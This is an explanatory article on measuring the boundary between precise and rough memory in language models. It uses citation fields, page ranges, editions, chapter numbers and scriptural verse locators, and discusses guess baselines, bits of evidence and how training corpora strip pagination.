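# Testing what language models know precisely and what they know only roughly, using page numbers, editions and chapter titles

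## What a reference can reveal about a model's memory

A large language model learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of it. In the process it learns facts, including who wrote particular books and papers, what they argue and where they appeared, but it learns some of these much better than others. A model may summarise a paper accurately and name its authors, yet give page numbers that belong to no article. The line between what a model can and cannot state correctly from memory is its knowledge boundary. References are useful for finding this boundary because a single reference contains both details that many texts repeat and details that hardly any do.

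The fields of a reference are the title, first author, year, venue (the journal or conference), volume, pages and sometimes a DOI (a permanent identifier). The page range is also a locator, a detail that readers use to find the right place in a work, like a chapter, verse or section number.

### One reference, field by field

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on twenty computer science topics and checked the references by hand. GPT-4.1 is an older OpenAI model with training data up to June 2024. One of the references was meant to be *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), by Lewis, Perez and colleagues, which describes a way to let a language model look things up while it writes.

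| Field | GPT-4.1's answer | Published record |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks | the same |
| Authors | Lewis, Perez, Piktus, Petroni, Karpukhin, Goyal, Riedel | the same first six, then six more, the last two being Riedel and Kiela |
| Year | 2023 | 2020 |
| Venue | Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics (TACL) | Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) |
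| Volume | 11 | 33 |
| Pages | 945–963 | 9459–9474 |

The title is correct word for word, but that is weaker evidence of memory than it seems. Retrieval-augmented generation was one of Niimi's twenty topics, so the model very probably got the first half of the title from the prompt and had to recall only the second half.

Six authors in the right order are harder to explain as a guess. After the sixth, GPT-4.1 skipped to Sebastian Riedel, who is eleventh of twelve, and stopped there. The shortened reference that Niimi compares against gives the first six names and then the last author, Douwe Kiela, so Riedel is a mismatch. But Riedel is a real co-author, and a scorer who only marks the name wrong loses evidence that the model had linked him to this paper, or at least to this group of people.

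No version of the paper dates from 2023. Lewis and colleagues posted the preprint in May 2020 and last revised it in April 2021. Niimi thinks GPT-4.1 rarely recalls a year as part of a record, and instead fills in a period when the topic was busy. But the prompt may have led GPT-4.1 to 2023, since it asked for "recent" papers and gave a template with 2023 already in the year field. All four of the wrong references that Niimi prints beside the true ones are dated 2023. The template can't fully explain the error, because under the same prompt GPT-4.1 correctly dated other well-known papers to 2020 and 2021. Still, an error that the prompt may have caused is poor evidence about memory.

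The venue and volume match the wrong year. Volume 11 of TACL is the 2023 volume, and the computer science bibliography dblp lists its contents under *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Volume 11* (2023). They include a paper on retrieval-augmented generation at pages 1–17 and a paper on retrieval that Patrick Lewis co-wrote at pages 902–921. GPT-4.1 may have assigned the famous paper to a journal that published related papers. The venue would then be a substituted value, which belongs to a different real work, rather than a fabricated value, which has no source. Niimi attributes this case to fields that training texts seldom repeat, and uses another example for confusion between similar papers. The contents of volume 11 are consistent with both explanations. The volume number is hardly a separate error, because it follows from the journal and the year.

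No article in the volume occupies pages 945–963. The nearest ones in dblp run from 941 to 959 and from 960 to 973, so the range begins inside one article and ends inside the next. It is still a rather good imitation, because the volume runs to page 1771 and 19 pages is an ordinary length for an article there.

GPT-4.1's page range begins at 945, and the real paper begins on page 9459. Models handle text in pieces called tokens, and *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes how GPT-style systems cut long numbers into groups of three digits from the left. This would split 9459 into 945 and 9. A fragment of the true page number may have survived in the model, or the match may be chance. The other three wrong references can't help decide which, because none of the true starting pages has four digits. A larger test could settle it by counting how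 often a wrong first page matches the opening digits of the right one.

The paper had 12,218 citations in Google Scholar when Niimi looked in October 2025, so obscurity does not explain any of this. Niimi uses citation count as a proxy for exposure, meaning how often a fact appeared in the training data. But a blog post that discusses the paper will repeat its title and first author and leave out the page numbers, which appear almost only in reference lists. So even for a heavily cited paper, two fields of the same reference can have very different exposure.

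### Why a page range comes out either way

Whatever a language model retains of a paper is spread across its parameters, the many numbers that training adjusts so that the model better predicts the next token. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked how a small model with 44 million parameters (not counting its word embeddings) learned facts during training. They trained it on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birth date and an employer, and tested it on sentences with new wording, so that remembering the training sentences would not help.

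Drawing on earlier work, they roughly describe how such models recall facts about a person. Early layers combine the parts of a name into one internal representation. Middle layers use it as a key to look up stored information about the person. A late layer then selects the attribute needed to complete the sentence. For a reference, the title would presumably correspond to the name and "pages" to the attribute, though the experiment did not include papers.

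The order of learning matters more for page numbers. Zucchet and colleagues found that the model first learned the general spread of values, such as which birthplaces are common. It then stalled, performing only as well as an ideal predictor that knows nothing about any individual, and the length of the stall grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It learned who was born where only after that. If references work the same way, a model learns early that a page range is two numbers joined by a dash, the second somewhat larger than the first, and learns the range for a particular paper much later or never. As soon as the model in the study began to learn about individuals, it also began to give overconfident wrong values for people it had never seen, although with less confidence than for people it had seen.

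There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, relate producing statements to judging them. Take a half-and-half mix of true statements and random false ones, and call a statement true whenever the model gives it more than a threshold probability. Let *m* be the share of wrong verdicts. Then, for a model fresh from its first stage of training,

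error rate ≥ 2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are off, which the paper argues is small at this stage. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that never saw one cannot separate the true date from the others, and *m* is large. Each person also has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so the middle term nearly vanishes. One consequence is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, such a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof is about facts without a pattern in general. Page ranges look like a good fit, with far more than 364 wrong values for each right one.

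A model could avoid these errors by abstaining (declining to answer or leaving a field blank). Kalai and colleagues argue that later training and testing discourage this, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Three chatbots, without searching the web, gave three different titles for Kalai's dissertation, and none got the title or the year right.

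Niimi's prompt also allowed the model to leave blank any field it was unsure about. GPT-4.1 still filled in the pages for Lewis and colleagues. It may have used this option elsewhere, since one wholly invented reference in the same study has no volume or pages.

Niimi ran the model closed-book, so it answered from its parameters alone, with no search or supplied documents. The paper that GPT-4.1 misplaced, by Lewis and colleagues, describes the alternative. It starts from the observation that models store facts in their parameters but have limited ability to access them precisely, and it adds a searchable index of Wikipedia as a second memory. This is sensible for ordinary use, but it spoils a memory test, because a correct page range may show only that the search worked.

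### Gist and verbatim memory

Fuzzy-trace theory, which Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd proposed for human memory, distinguishes remembering what something was about from remembering its exact form. On this theory, a person stores a verbatim trace and a gist trace of an experience in parallel. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* illustrates them with a bank robbery, in which the verbatim trace holds the red of the robber's jacket and the gist trace holds the fact that someone robbed a bank.

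*Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model* (Liu and Brainerd, 2026) gives the example of a person who has read the words *pine*, *oak* and *willow* and must say whether *maple* was among them. The verbatim trace lets the person reject *maple*, while the gist trace, "I read the names of a few trees", makes them more likely to accept it. The verbatim trace becomes inaccessible sooner than the gist trace.

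Experimenters can change one memory trace without changing the other, which is evidence that the two are distinct. In earlier experiments that Liu and Brainerd review, showing words repeatedly raised a measure of verbatim memory but did not change the gist measures, while adding more members of a category raised the gist measures. Their own analysis of 176 experimental conditions from 26 articles supports using the simplified test to separate the two.

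GPT-4.1's reference looks like gist without verbatim detail. The people and subject are right, the venue is plausible for the field, and the page range has the right format but the wrong digits. *Beyond Math* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) applies both terms to language models, but only to describe styles of recall, and explicitly makes no claim about mechanisms inside the network. One of its experiments shows why the distinction is still useful. Jiang and Ferraro asked models which show, film or novel a passage came from, then replaced the characters' names with names from another culture. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98% to 40%. In a separate check, human accuracy on the story questions changed by at most 2.2 percentage points after the replacement, so the meaning had survived and the models had been relying on exact surface details.

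The claim of two separate stores applies less easily to language models. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) finds that models' word-for-word memory is entangled with their general ability to model language. That sounds closer to the older view of human memory as a single trace, which *Context and target recollection for words and pictures in young adults* contrasts with fuzzy-trace theory. Forgetting also differs, because a person's verbatim trace fades with time, while a model's parameters don't change between questions. If a model can't give a page range, it may never have learned it, or later training may have damaged the memory, as happened to old facts when Zucchet and colleagues trained their model on facts about new people.

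For models, then, these terms describe performance. A model has gist memory of something when it knows its general content or identity but not its exact form, and verbatim memory when it can reproduce an exact string, such as a sentence, title or page range. Zucchet and colleagues instead distinguish memorizing the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" from knowing the fact however someone words it. A model that gives the page range 9459–9474 for every phrasing of the question has both knowledge in their sense and verbatim memory of the string.

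### What the test can ask, and why it uses references

The Lewis reference bears on three questions, and a model can do well on one while failing another. The simplest question is what the model can state. It can give a title and six authors, but not a page range.

A reference can also reveal how precisely a model can state what it remembers. The model might be able to give the exact page of a passage in a book, the chapter, or only the half of the book it appears in. A model without the page number 9459 might still have placed the paper late in a very long volume, but Niimi's form only accepted an exact page range. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about dates, noting that test-takers bluff with "September 30" when they can only support "sometime in autumn".

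The remaining question is whether the model can tell its reliable details from its unreliable ones. Researchers usually measure this by calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a well-calibrated model assigns 80% confidence to a set of details, about 80% of them are right. GPT-4.1 had no place to state its confidence, so its reference shows only that it filled in the doubtful fields instead of leaving them blank.

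*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) found directions in a model's internal activity that mark whether it recognises a person or thing as one it can recall facts about. This signal may be misleading for references, because a model can recognise a famous paper without knowing its page numbers. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared how strongly ten open models leaned towards answering and towards abstaining just before the first word of a reply. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance for every model on every benchmark, but on average the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones, with a range from 11% to 41%. Those questions had no definite answer or lacked a passage needed to answer them, so the figure may not apply to page ranges that exist but that the model doesn't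 know.

A wrong answer also doesn't show why the model gave it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an error need not come from random guessing, and that an apparent error may be a valid answer missing from the answer key.

Bibliographic details keep that last problem manageable because people can check them. The contents list of one journal volume was enough to show that no article occupies pages 945–963, and nobody had to judge whether the model had "understood" the paper. Bibliographic details also come in ordered levels, since a page lies in a chapter and a chapter in a half of the book. A tester can therefore find the level at which a model's answers stop being right, while a yes-or-no fact would show only whether the model was right or wrong.

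Some fields in a reference are nearly impossible to guess. dblp lists 98 articles in volume 11 of TACL. Someone who had every page range in that volume, but didn't know which article each belonged to, would pick the right one about once in a hundred tries, and GPT-4.1 would have needed the right volume first. Other fields are much easier to guess. A reader who knows that NeurIPS volume 33 appeared in 2020 and volume 34 in 2021 can work out the volume number for 2023 without having seen it.

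## Choosing works and details that cannot be guessed

A model can give a correct answer without remembering it. BERT, an early language model from Google, might answer that the actor Jean Marais spoke French because it had learned something about Marais, or only because Jean is a common French name. *E-BERT* (2019) dealt with this by prompting BERT for the language each name was common in, then removing from a standard test the facts that could be guessed from the names.

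Such cases are common. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, re-examined 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had counted as known to the model GPT-2 XL because it completed them correctly. They judged that 510 of the completions probably relied on shortcuts like the French name. In a separate check, they found that 365 of the facts were so obscure that the model had probably never memorised them.

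### What a correct answer is worth

For references, the remedy is to estimate how often a good guesser would get each field right without having seen the record. If that chance is *g*, a correct answer provides log₂(1/*g*) bits of evidence, one for each halving of the chance. A correct year provides 3 bits if eight years are equally plausible, and a correct start page in a 20,000-page volume provides about 14. Some volumes are that long; one paper in Niimi's study starts on page 18932 of NeurIPS volume 34.

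The difference between 3 and 14 is larger than it looks. If a tester initially gives a 10% chance that the model remembers a record, and assumes that it always answers correctly when it does, a correct year raises that chance to 47%. That leaves the tester unsure whether the model remembers the record, whereas a correct start page raises the chance above 99.9%.

| Detail | What the guesser already has | Chance of a correct guess | Bits |
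|---|---|---|---|
| Year | eight equally likely years | 1 in 8 | 3 |
| Year | eight years, one with half of the papers | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| NeurIPS volume | the year | certain | 0 |
| Start page | the length of the volume, 20,000 pages | 1 in 20,000 | 14.3 |
| Start page | the start pages of all its articles, about 1,700 | 1 in 1,700 | 10.7 |
| End page | the start page and the usual length | perhaps 1 in 2 | 1 |
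| ISBN | all but the five digits for the title | 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 |

The second row matters because publication years bunch together. If half the papers on a topic date from one year and the rest are spread evenly over seven others, the entropy (a measure of average uncertainty) is 2.4 bits. But a model that always answers with the most common year is right half the time, so a correct answer counts for only 1 bit. Testers should therefore measure how easily a year can be guessed by the success rate of the best single guess.

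The 14 bits are an upper limit for a similar reason. If articles average 12 pages, a 20,000-page volume has only about 1,700 start pages, and a guesser who knew them all could rule out every other page. That would still leave more than 10 bits, which is plenty.

Privacy researchers count in the same way. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a small model's training text, then compared the probability of that number with that of every other nine-digit number. The comparison is necessary because a fluent model gives natural phrases a high probability whether or not it has seen them, while random digits have no such advantage. The planted number ranked first and was about 15 times as likely as the second-ranked number, which differed from it in one digit. The score is log₂ of the number of candidates minus log₂ of the true answer's rank, so here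 it was the maximum, about 30 bits. The paper calls this score "exposure", but it doesn't measure how often a fact appeared in training, so "rank score" is a less misleading name.

A tester who can read the model's probabilities can treat page numbers the same way, by ranking the true start page of an article against the start pages of every other article in the volume. Volume 11 of TACL has 98 articles, so the rank score could reach 6.6 bits. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) calculates that chance alone would give a median score of 1 bit and an average of about 1.44 bits over a large set.

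A high rank does not guarantee a correct answer, though. In the *Secret Sharer* experiment, the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, so a simple completion would have missed the planted number. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) therefore separately measures whether the model produces the secret.

### Details that a model can compute

A NeurIPS volume number is the year minus 1987, and a *Communications of the ACM* volume number is the year minus 1957. Like the Lewis reference, at least two of the other wrong references that Niimi prints give the volume that matches their wrong year, 36 for NeurIPS and 66 for *Communications of the ACM*. A model that has learned these patterns gets the volume right whenever it gets the venue and year right, so a scorer who gives credit for all three fields counts some of the same memory twice.

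The last digit of a 13-digit ISBN can be calculated from the first twelve. These are multiplied alternately by 1 and 3, and the last digit brings the sum of the products to a multiple of ten. For 978-0-306-40615 the sum is 93, so the last digit is 7. The beginning is nearly as easy to guess, because most ISBNs start with 978 and the publisher's other books share the 0-306, which leaves only 40615 to identify the book. Some DOIs can be worked out too. In *Physical Review Letters* they consist of a fixed prefix, the journal's name, the volume and the article number, so a model that has the rest of the record can assemble one.

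End pages can be roughly guessed from start pages. Of four real NeurIPS papers whose page ranges Niimi gives, two run to 12 pages, one to 16 and one to 25. Adding 11 to each start page would therefore give the correct end page for two of the four. Four papers are too few for a reliable rate, but a correct page range deserves little more credit than a correct start page.

Chapter titles are harder to assess because nobody can list all the possible titles. A reader could guess from the subject that Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* has a chapter called "Natural Selection", but hardly anyone would guess that *Moby-Dick* opens with "Loomings". *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) dealt with a similar problem by having a language model select facts from Wikipedia that it judged impossible to guess and that had one clear answer. For chapter titles, it would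 be safer to give several people the subject of the book and the position of the chapter, and drop any title that they often guess correctly.

### Baselines and control works

Counting works for the other fields too. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) reports a guess-only baseline in which six leading models had to answer questions about collections of documents without the documents, guessing when unsure. By luck alone, they would have answered about 3% of the questions correctly, all of them yes/no or two-way choices.

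For a reference, the baseline prompt should give only the topic and venue, withholding the title and authors. For example, it might ask when a NeurIPS paper on retrieval-augmented generation appeared, and on which page. But that clue may be enough for the model to recall the famous paper by Lewis and colleagues, in which case the baseline includes some of the memory it is supposed to exclude. A table of the most common year for each topic and venue avoids this problem, but may be less accurate than the model's guesses. The cautious choice is to run both and use the higher score as the baseline.

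Invented works show what a model answers when it cannot have memorized the answer. Saynova and colleagues collected more than 8,000 confident completions by GPT-2 XL about made-up people. They counted a completion as confident if it was among the model's top three answers for at least five wordings of the question. So an answer may be a guess even if the model gives it for several wordings.

Asking about invented titles would also reveal a model's default years, surnames and page numbers. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found such defaults even when they asked 38 models for real references. One small model, Qwen3 8B, used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics. If that model correctly names a Smith as the first author, that is very little evidence that it knows the work.

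Works published after the training cutoff have real publication records, so a tester can score a model's answers, and any correct answer should be a guess. But the cutoff is uncertain. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) warn in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* that companies report these dates themselves. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic gives August 2025 as the limit of reliable knowledge but January 2026 as the end of the training data. It is sensible to choose works published at least several months after the later date.

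New works also differ from old ones in ways unrelated to memory. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight datasets for testing whether a model had trained on a text. On all eight, a simple program that did not use the model beat the best published method. One dataset compared Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 with pages about events after the start of 2023. Checking only whether a page mentioned a date from 2023 or later identified 52.3% of the older pages, while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones as older. The best published method identified 43.2% at the same error rate.

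References have the same weakness. A model that tends to answer "2020" will do badly on the years of 2026 papers, no matter how much it remembers about older ones. Page numbers allow a fairer comparison if the old and new works come from the same venue and from volumes of similar length.

A useful case is a paper that circulated as a preprint before the training cutoff but received its journal page numbers afterwards. The model may have learned its title, authors and argument very well, but it cannot have learned its page range.

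### Estimating exposure

The test also needs older works that appeared in training with different frequencies, much as Rao and Callison-Burch separate popular papers from little-cited ones. For most models, nobody outside the company can count how often a record appeared in training, so testers rely on indirect measures.

Citation count is the usual measure of a paper's exposure in the training data, but some of the citing works may not be in that data. Niimi's counts include 16 months of citations made after GPT-4.1's training data ends, which inflates the apparent exposure of recent papers most. Counts also depend on the database. Smith and colleagues note that OpenAlex, an open index of research, undercounts books compared with Google Scholar.

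Smith and colleagues used the number of works on a topic as their measure. They acknowledge that it mixes repetition with the number of separate facts to remember, since a bigger topic brings more of both. Topic size and model size together explained 60% of the variation in reference quality among 16 models.

Saynova and colleagues used page views, which count readers, while sales count buyers, and neither group necessarily writes anything. A cookbook can sell a million copies and appear in hardly any bibliographies, while a monograph on logic can sell a few hundred copies and appear in thousands of bibliographies.

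A few models were trained on public collections such as the Pile, so researchers know which texts the models saw. Das and colleagues recommend testing on these models. A tester could search the collection for the page range next to the title, and so measure how often the page range appears instead of how often the work does.

### Three ways of asking

Many studies ask for a list of references on a topic. Smith and colleagues requested ten at a time. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) requested 5, 10 or 15 in eight citation styles, for a total of about 12,000 references per model. A list prompt reveals only the topic, so producing most of the title still tests the model's memory.

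Its drawback is that the model chooses the works. Smith and colleagues point out that their scores describe each model's most confident outputs, and that different models choose different works. The references that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model was in effect given a harder test. When a reference is wrong, the tester also has to decide which real work, if any, it corresponds to.

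Instructions about the reference list also affect the result. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) had four models supply citations for 144 claims under five sets of instructions. When the instructions restricted the publication years, the share of references that exist fell by some of the largest amounts, although the format stayed correct. Presumably the restriction ruled out works that the models could recall. The prompt in *GhostCite* (2026) requires an exact number of references and does not allow an empty list, which may lead a model to list references beyond the works it can recall.

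The tester can instead name the work and ask for its record, which lets them control the exposure and compare models on the same works. But a prompt that names a work reveals part of the record. Rao and Callison-Burch supplied the title and first author, and counted the author field as correct if the first author's surname matched. Their models, which could search the web, scored 91.1% on this field, but this is almost no evidence of memory because the prompt already contained the surname. One error also leads to others in the same record, since a model that has written the wrong journal will probably add a volume and page numbers to match.

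Asking for a single field keeps errors in other fields from spoiling the answer. If the question asks on which page of NeurIPS volume 33 the Lewis paper starts, the model can't get the venue wrong. But such questions hardly resemble training text, where page numbers come at the end of a reference. The leading models that Calderon and colleagues tested could reproduce 95–98% of facts in their original context, yet without extra reasoning they failed to recall 25–33% of facts when asked in other ways. A good compromise is to print the reference in its usual order, stop just before the pages and let the model continue. Multiple-choice questions can help to diagnose the remaining failures, but with four options a correct answer gives only 2 bits of information.

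All of these prompts request a reference. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) criticises earlier studies for testing only prompts that do so. The error rates in those studies may not apply to references that a model adds unasked.

When models may leave answers blank, accuracy per answer and accuracy per question can rank them differently. Suppose one model fills in 20 of 50 page ranges and gets 5 right, while another fills in all 50 and gets 8 right. The first model has the higher accuracy per answer, 25% to 16%, but the lower accuracy per question, 10% to 16%. Calderon and colleagues leave non-answers out of their score, so a model that answered correctly once and declined seven times would get full marks. This hardly affected their results, because fewer than 5% of responses were non-answers or only partly right, but questions about page numbers could well produce more such responses.

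A prompt can also allow blanks but discourage them. Niimi (2025) argued in the first version of *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* that requiring structured output without explanations in effect disabled "I don't know", even though the prompt allowed empty fields. Running the test twice avoids this problem. Requiring every answer shows how much the model can produce, and allowing blanks shows whether it leaves out the answers it would get wrong.

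Example values, such as the year in Niimi's template, are easier to fix. The tester can replace the year with a neutral "YYYY", or change the example at random from one prompt to the next and check whether the answers change with it.

### Repeated answers and sample size

Language models usually pick each token with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Smith and colleagues used one prompt and turned the randomness off for most models by setting the temperature, which controls it, to 0. Calderon and colleagues drew eight answers at temperature 1 and required more than half of the scorable ones to be correct. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) measures how likely a text is to appear at least once in a given number of tries.

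Extra tries also help a model that is guessing. Eight independent guesses among eight equally likely years include the right one 66% of the time, compared with 0.04% for a start page in a 20,000-page volume. Requiring a majority of correct answers is stricter, but it does not protect against a stable guess. A model that answers "2020" every time gets eight out of eight on every paper from 2020.

Collecting more answers about each work doesn't enlarge the sample of works either, so eight answers about each of 50 works still give a sample of 50. Smith and colleagues give a similar caution about their 384 combinations of model and topic. Because the combinations share models and topics, the results are more uncertain than the standard formulas suggest.

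If a model gets 5 out of 50 right, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 4% to 21% by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions. This assumes that the 50 works are a random sample of the group they represent. What the result means depends on the field. Guessing among eight equally likely years would give about six correct answers, so five correct years are no evidence of memory. Guessing start pages would give only about one correct answer across 400 tests of 50 works each, so five correct start pages are overwhelming evidence that the model remembers some of them, though they don't show precisely how many.

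A test that compares several levels of exposure needs a few hundred works at each level. With only 50 at each, 5 correct answers at one level and 10 at another give overlapping confidence intervals, 4–21% and 11–33%, so even a doubling could be chance. No correct answers out of 50 would still be compatible with a true rate of 7%. With 400 works, 40 correct answers give a narrower interval of 7–13%.

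## Fixing the right answer when editions and translations differ

Each question also needs an answer key, and a question about a page in a book can have many correct answers because page numbers vary between editions. A passage two thirds of the way through a novel falls on about page 200 of a 300-page hardback and about page 280 of a 420-page paperback. Papers have the same problem on a smaller scale. The paper by Lewis and colleagues, for example, starts on page 9459 of the proceedings but on page 1 of the preprint.

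A tester could accept the page number from any edition, as some answer keys do for versions of a paper, but that makes the question easier to guess. In a 350-page book, a random guess has a 1 in 350 chance of matching one particular page, so a correct answer gives about 8.5 bits of evidence. If ten editions put the passage on ten different pages, the chance rises to 1 in 35, and a correct answer gives only about 5 bits. Using one edition as the key without naming it is worse, because a model that gives the right page for another edition gets no credit.

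Ideally, the question names the publisher, year and format. Alternatively, the tester can ask the model to choose an edition before giving the page, so that it can't give a page first and then look for an edition that might fit.

### Chapters that move

Chapter numbers are more stable than page numbers, but they can change too. *Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing* (Amalvy, Labatut and colleagues, 2026) compared three editions each of three novels, including Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, first published in 1818. Shelley revised the book heavily for the 1831 edition, expanding the first chapter and splitting it in two. As a result, the creature comes to life in chapter 4 of the first edition and chapter 5 of the revised one. The first edition also had three volumes that each began again at chapter 1, so "chapter 4" could mean any of three chapters.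 The plot differs a little too, because Shelley changed Elizabeth from Victor's cousin to an unrelated orphan.

Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* came out in both Britain and the United States in 1851, so the year doesn't identify the edition. The British editor censored the text and removed chapter 25. The British edition also lacks the epilogue, for unknown reasons. If a model is asked how the book is divided, the answer "135 chapters and an epilogue" is correct for the American edition but not the British one.

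Most of the wording stays the same between editions. The largest difference Amalvy and colleagues found was about 3.5 added, deleted or substituted tokens per hundred. A passage picked at random may well be identical in both editions, in which case a perfect quotation does not show which edition the model learned. *Pride and Prejudice*, the third novel they studied, would be a poor choice for this test because its later editions differ mainly in details such as modernised spelling.

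### Whether training text has page numbers

A model can learn a page number only if the number appears in its training text, and book collections often leave it out. The typists who made the first e-books for Project Gutenberg, a free online library, omitted page headers, footers and pagination. Project Gutenberg's *Volunteers' FAQ* still tells volunteers to remove headers and footers. Most other e-books have no fixed pages, because the text reflows to fit the screen. That probably applies to much of Books3, a collection of e-books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Meta trained its Llama models on Books3 and that long stretches of some books could be recovered from them.

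Chapter divisions survive in training text better than page numbers do. *The Pile* (2021) describes a converter, used on a collection of 17,868 e-books, that kept the chapter structure very close to the table of contents. Clues to the edition can survive too. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021) found that many files in an earlier collection, BookCorpus, still included the copyright notice. But BookCorpus came from Smashwords, a site for self-published e-books, which rarely have competing editions.

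Scanned books start out with page numbers. *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that processed text produced by optical character recognition (OCR) from 983,004 Harvard Library volumes. The program checks the first five and last five lines of every page and deletes any line of at most eight characters that contains at least one digit and at most one non-digit. It deleted 433.7 million lines from 99.7% of the volumes, with a median of about one per page. Not all of them were page numbers. For example, the program deleted the most lines per page from *The American ready reckoner*, a book of multiplication tables.

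The deletions are practical, because a page number interrupts a sentence and looks like noise once a program joins the pages into continuous text. Lowry-Duda and colleagues acknowledge that such marks have bibliographic value and point users who want them to the unmodified OCR text in the 2025 release. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) explains that the release also had a cleaned version, with page numbers removed "whenever possible". At least three language models have trained on the 2025 collection, including talkie-1930, which trained only on English texts from before 1931. Before asking such a model for a page number, a tester should find out which version it trained on.

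Scholarly e-texts often keep page numbers in the markup. The University of Michigan's *AmVerse FAQs #2*, a guide for people preparing a collection of American verse, tells them to record each printed number inside a page-break tag. A converter that strips the tags will also remove the numbers.

Whether a paper's page numbers reach a language model's training text depends on the software that extracts text from the PDF. olmOCR-Bench, a standard test for these tools, rewards them for leaving out headers and footers. *LightOnOCR* (2026) describes a tool trained to keep them, because the goal was a full transcription, including page numbers. The tool's versions scored only about 20 to 31 on that part of the test. Many journals and proceedings print an article's full page range at the top or bottom of its first page. If the software removes that line, the language model has to learn the range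 from other papers' reference lists.

A model could have memorized a novel without learning the page number of any sentence in it. It might still learn some page numbers from indexes, tables of contents and scholarly citations. But a citation usually gives the page in one place and the edition in another, often at the end of the book, so the model may learn that a passage is on "p. 47" without learning which edition that refers to. A model's failure to give a passage's page number in a particular paperback is therefore very weak evidence about its memory of the book.

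### Locators that editions share

Some works have locators that don't depend on the edition. Readers find passages in the Bible and the Quran by chapter and verse, in Shakespeare by act and scene, in Plato by Stephanus number, and in Aristotle by Bekker number. Stephanus and Bekker numbers began as the page numbers of Henri Estienne's 1578 Plato and Immanuel Bekker's 1831 Aristotle, and later editors printed these numbers in the margins of their own editions. The *Republic* therefore starts at 327a in any scholarly edition, whatever page that falls on.

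Cleaning can destroy these too. The Harvard program would delete "327a" if the OCR software had put it on its own line near the top or bottom of the page, because only one of its four characters is a letter.

Not all editions agree on shared locators, either. Psalm 19 in Hebrew Bibles is Psalm 18 in the Latin Vulgate. *Targum* (Rapacz and Smywiński-Pohl, 2026), which collected 651 translations of the New Testament, found that some divide a verse into 6a and 6b or merge verses 6 to 8. Line numbers in Shakespeare's prose scenes depend on the width of the column. The question should name the numbering system whenever there is more than one.

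With those precautions, a tester can ask for a precise location that doesn't depend on pagination. *Benchmarking Generative AI on Quranic Knowledge* did this with 881 multiple-choice questions about 200 Quranic verses. Fanar-1-9B, an Arabic-focused model, correctly answered 41% of the questions about meaning but identified the right verse only 15.6% of the time.

This looks as if the model remembers the gist but not where it appears, but the two scores are not directly comparable. If each question had four options, a model that knew 21% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 41%. Guessing the right verse out of 200 would succeed only 0.5% of the time. After allowing for guessing, the comparison is closer to 21% against 15%. The verse task may also have been hard for reasons other than memory, since a search system that could return five verses included the right one only 45.1% of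 the time.

Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026), in *IslamicMMLU*, provide a better comparison, because all their questions had four options. One task gave a chapter and verse number and asked for the text. Another gave the text of a verse and asked for the chapter, and a third asked how many verses a chapter has. They tested 26 models, and these six show the range of results:

| Model | Text from verse number | Chapter from text | Number of verses |
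|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.1% | 99.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 96.6% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.3% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 41.5% | 78.5% | 99.1% |
| Fanar | 39.9% | 75.3% | 82.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 26.6% | 40.3% | 29.8% |

DeepSeek v3.2 and Fanar recognised the chapter much more often than the verse. GPT-4.1, the model that misplaced the Lewis paper, did about equally well on both. The best models scored close to the maximum, so they know the verse numbers well, at least for this book.

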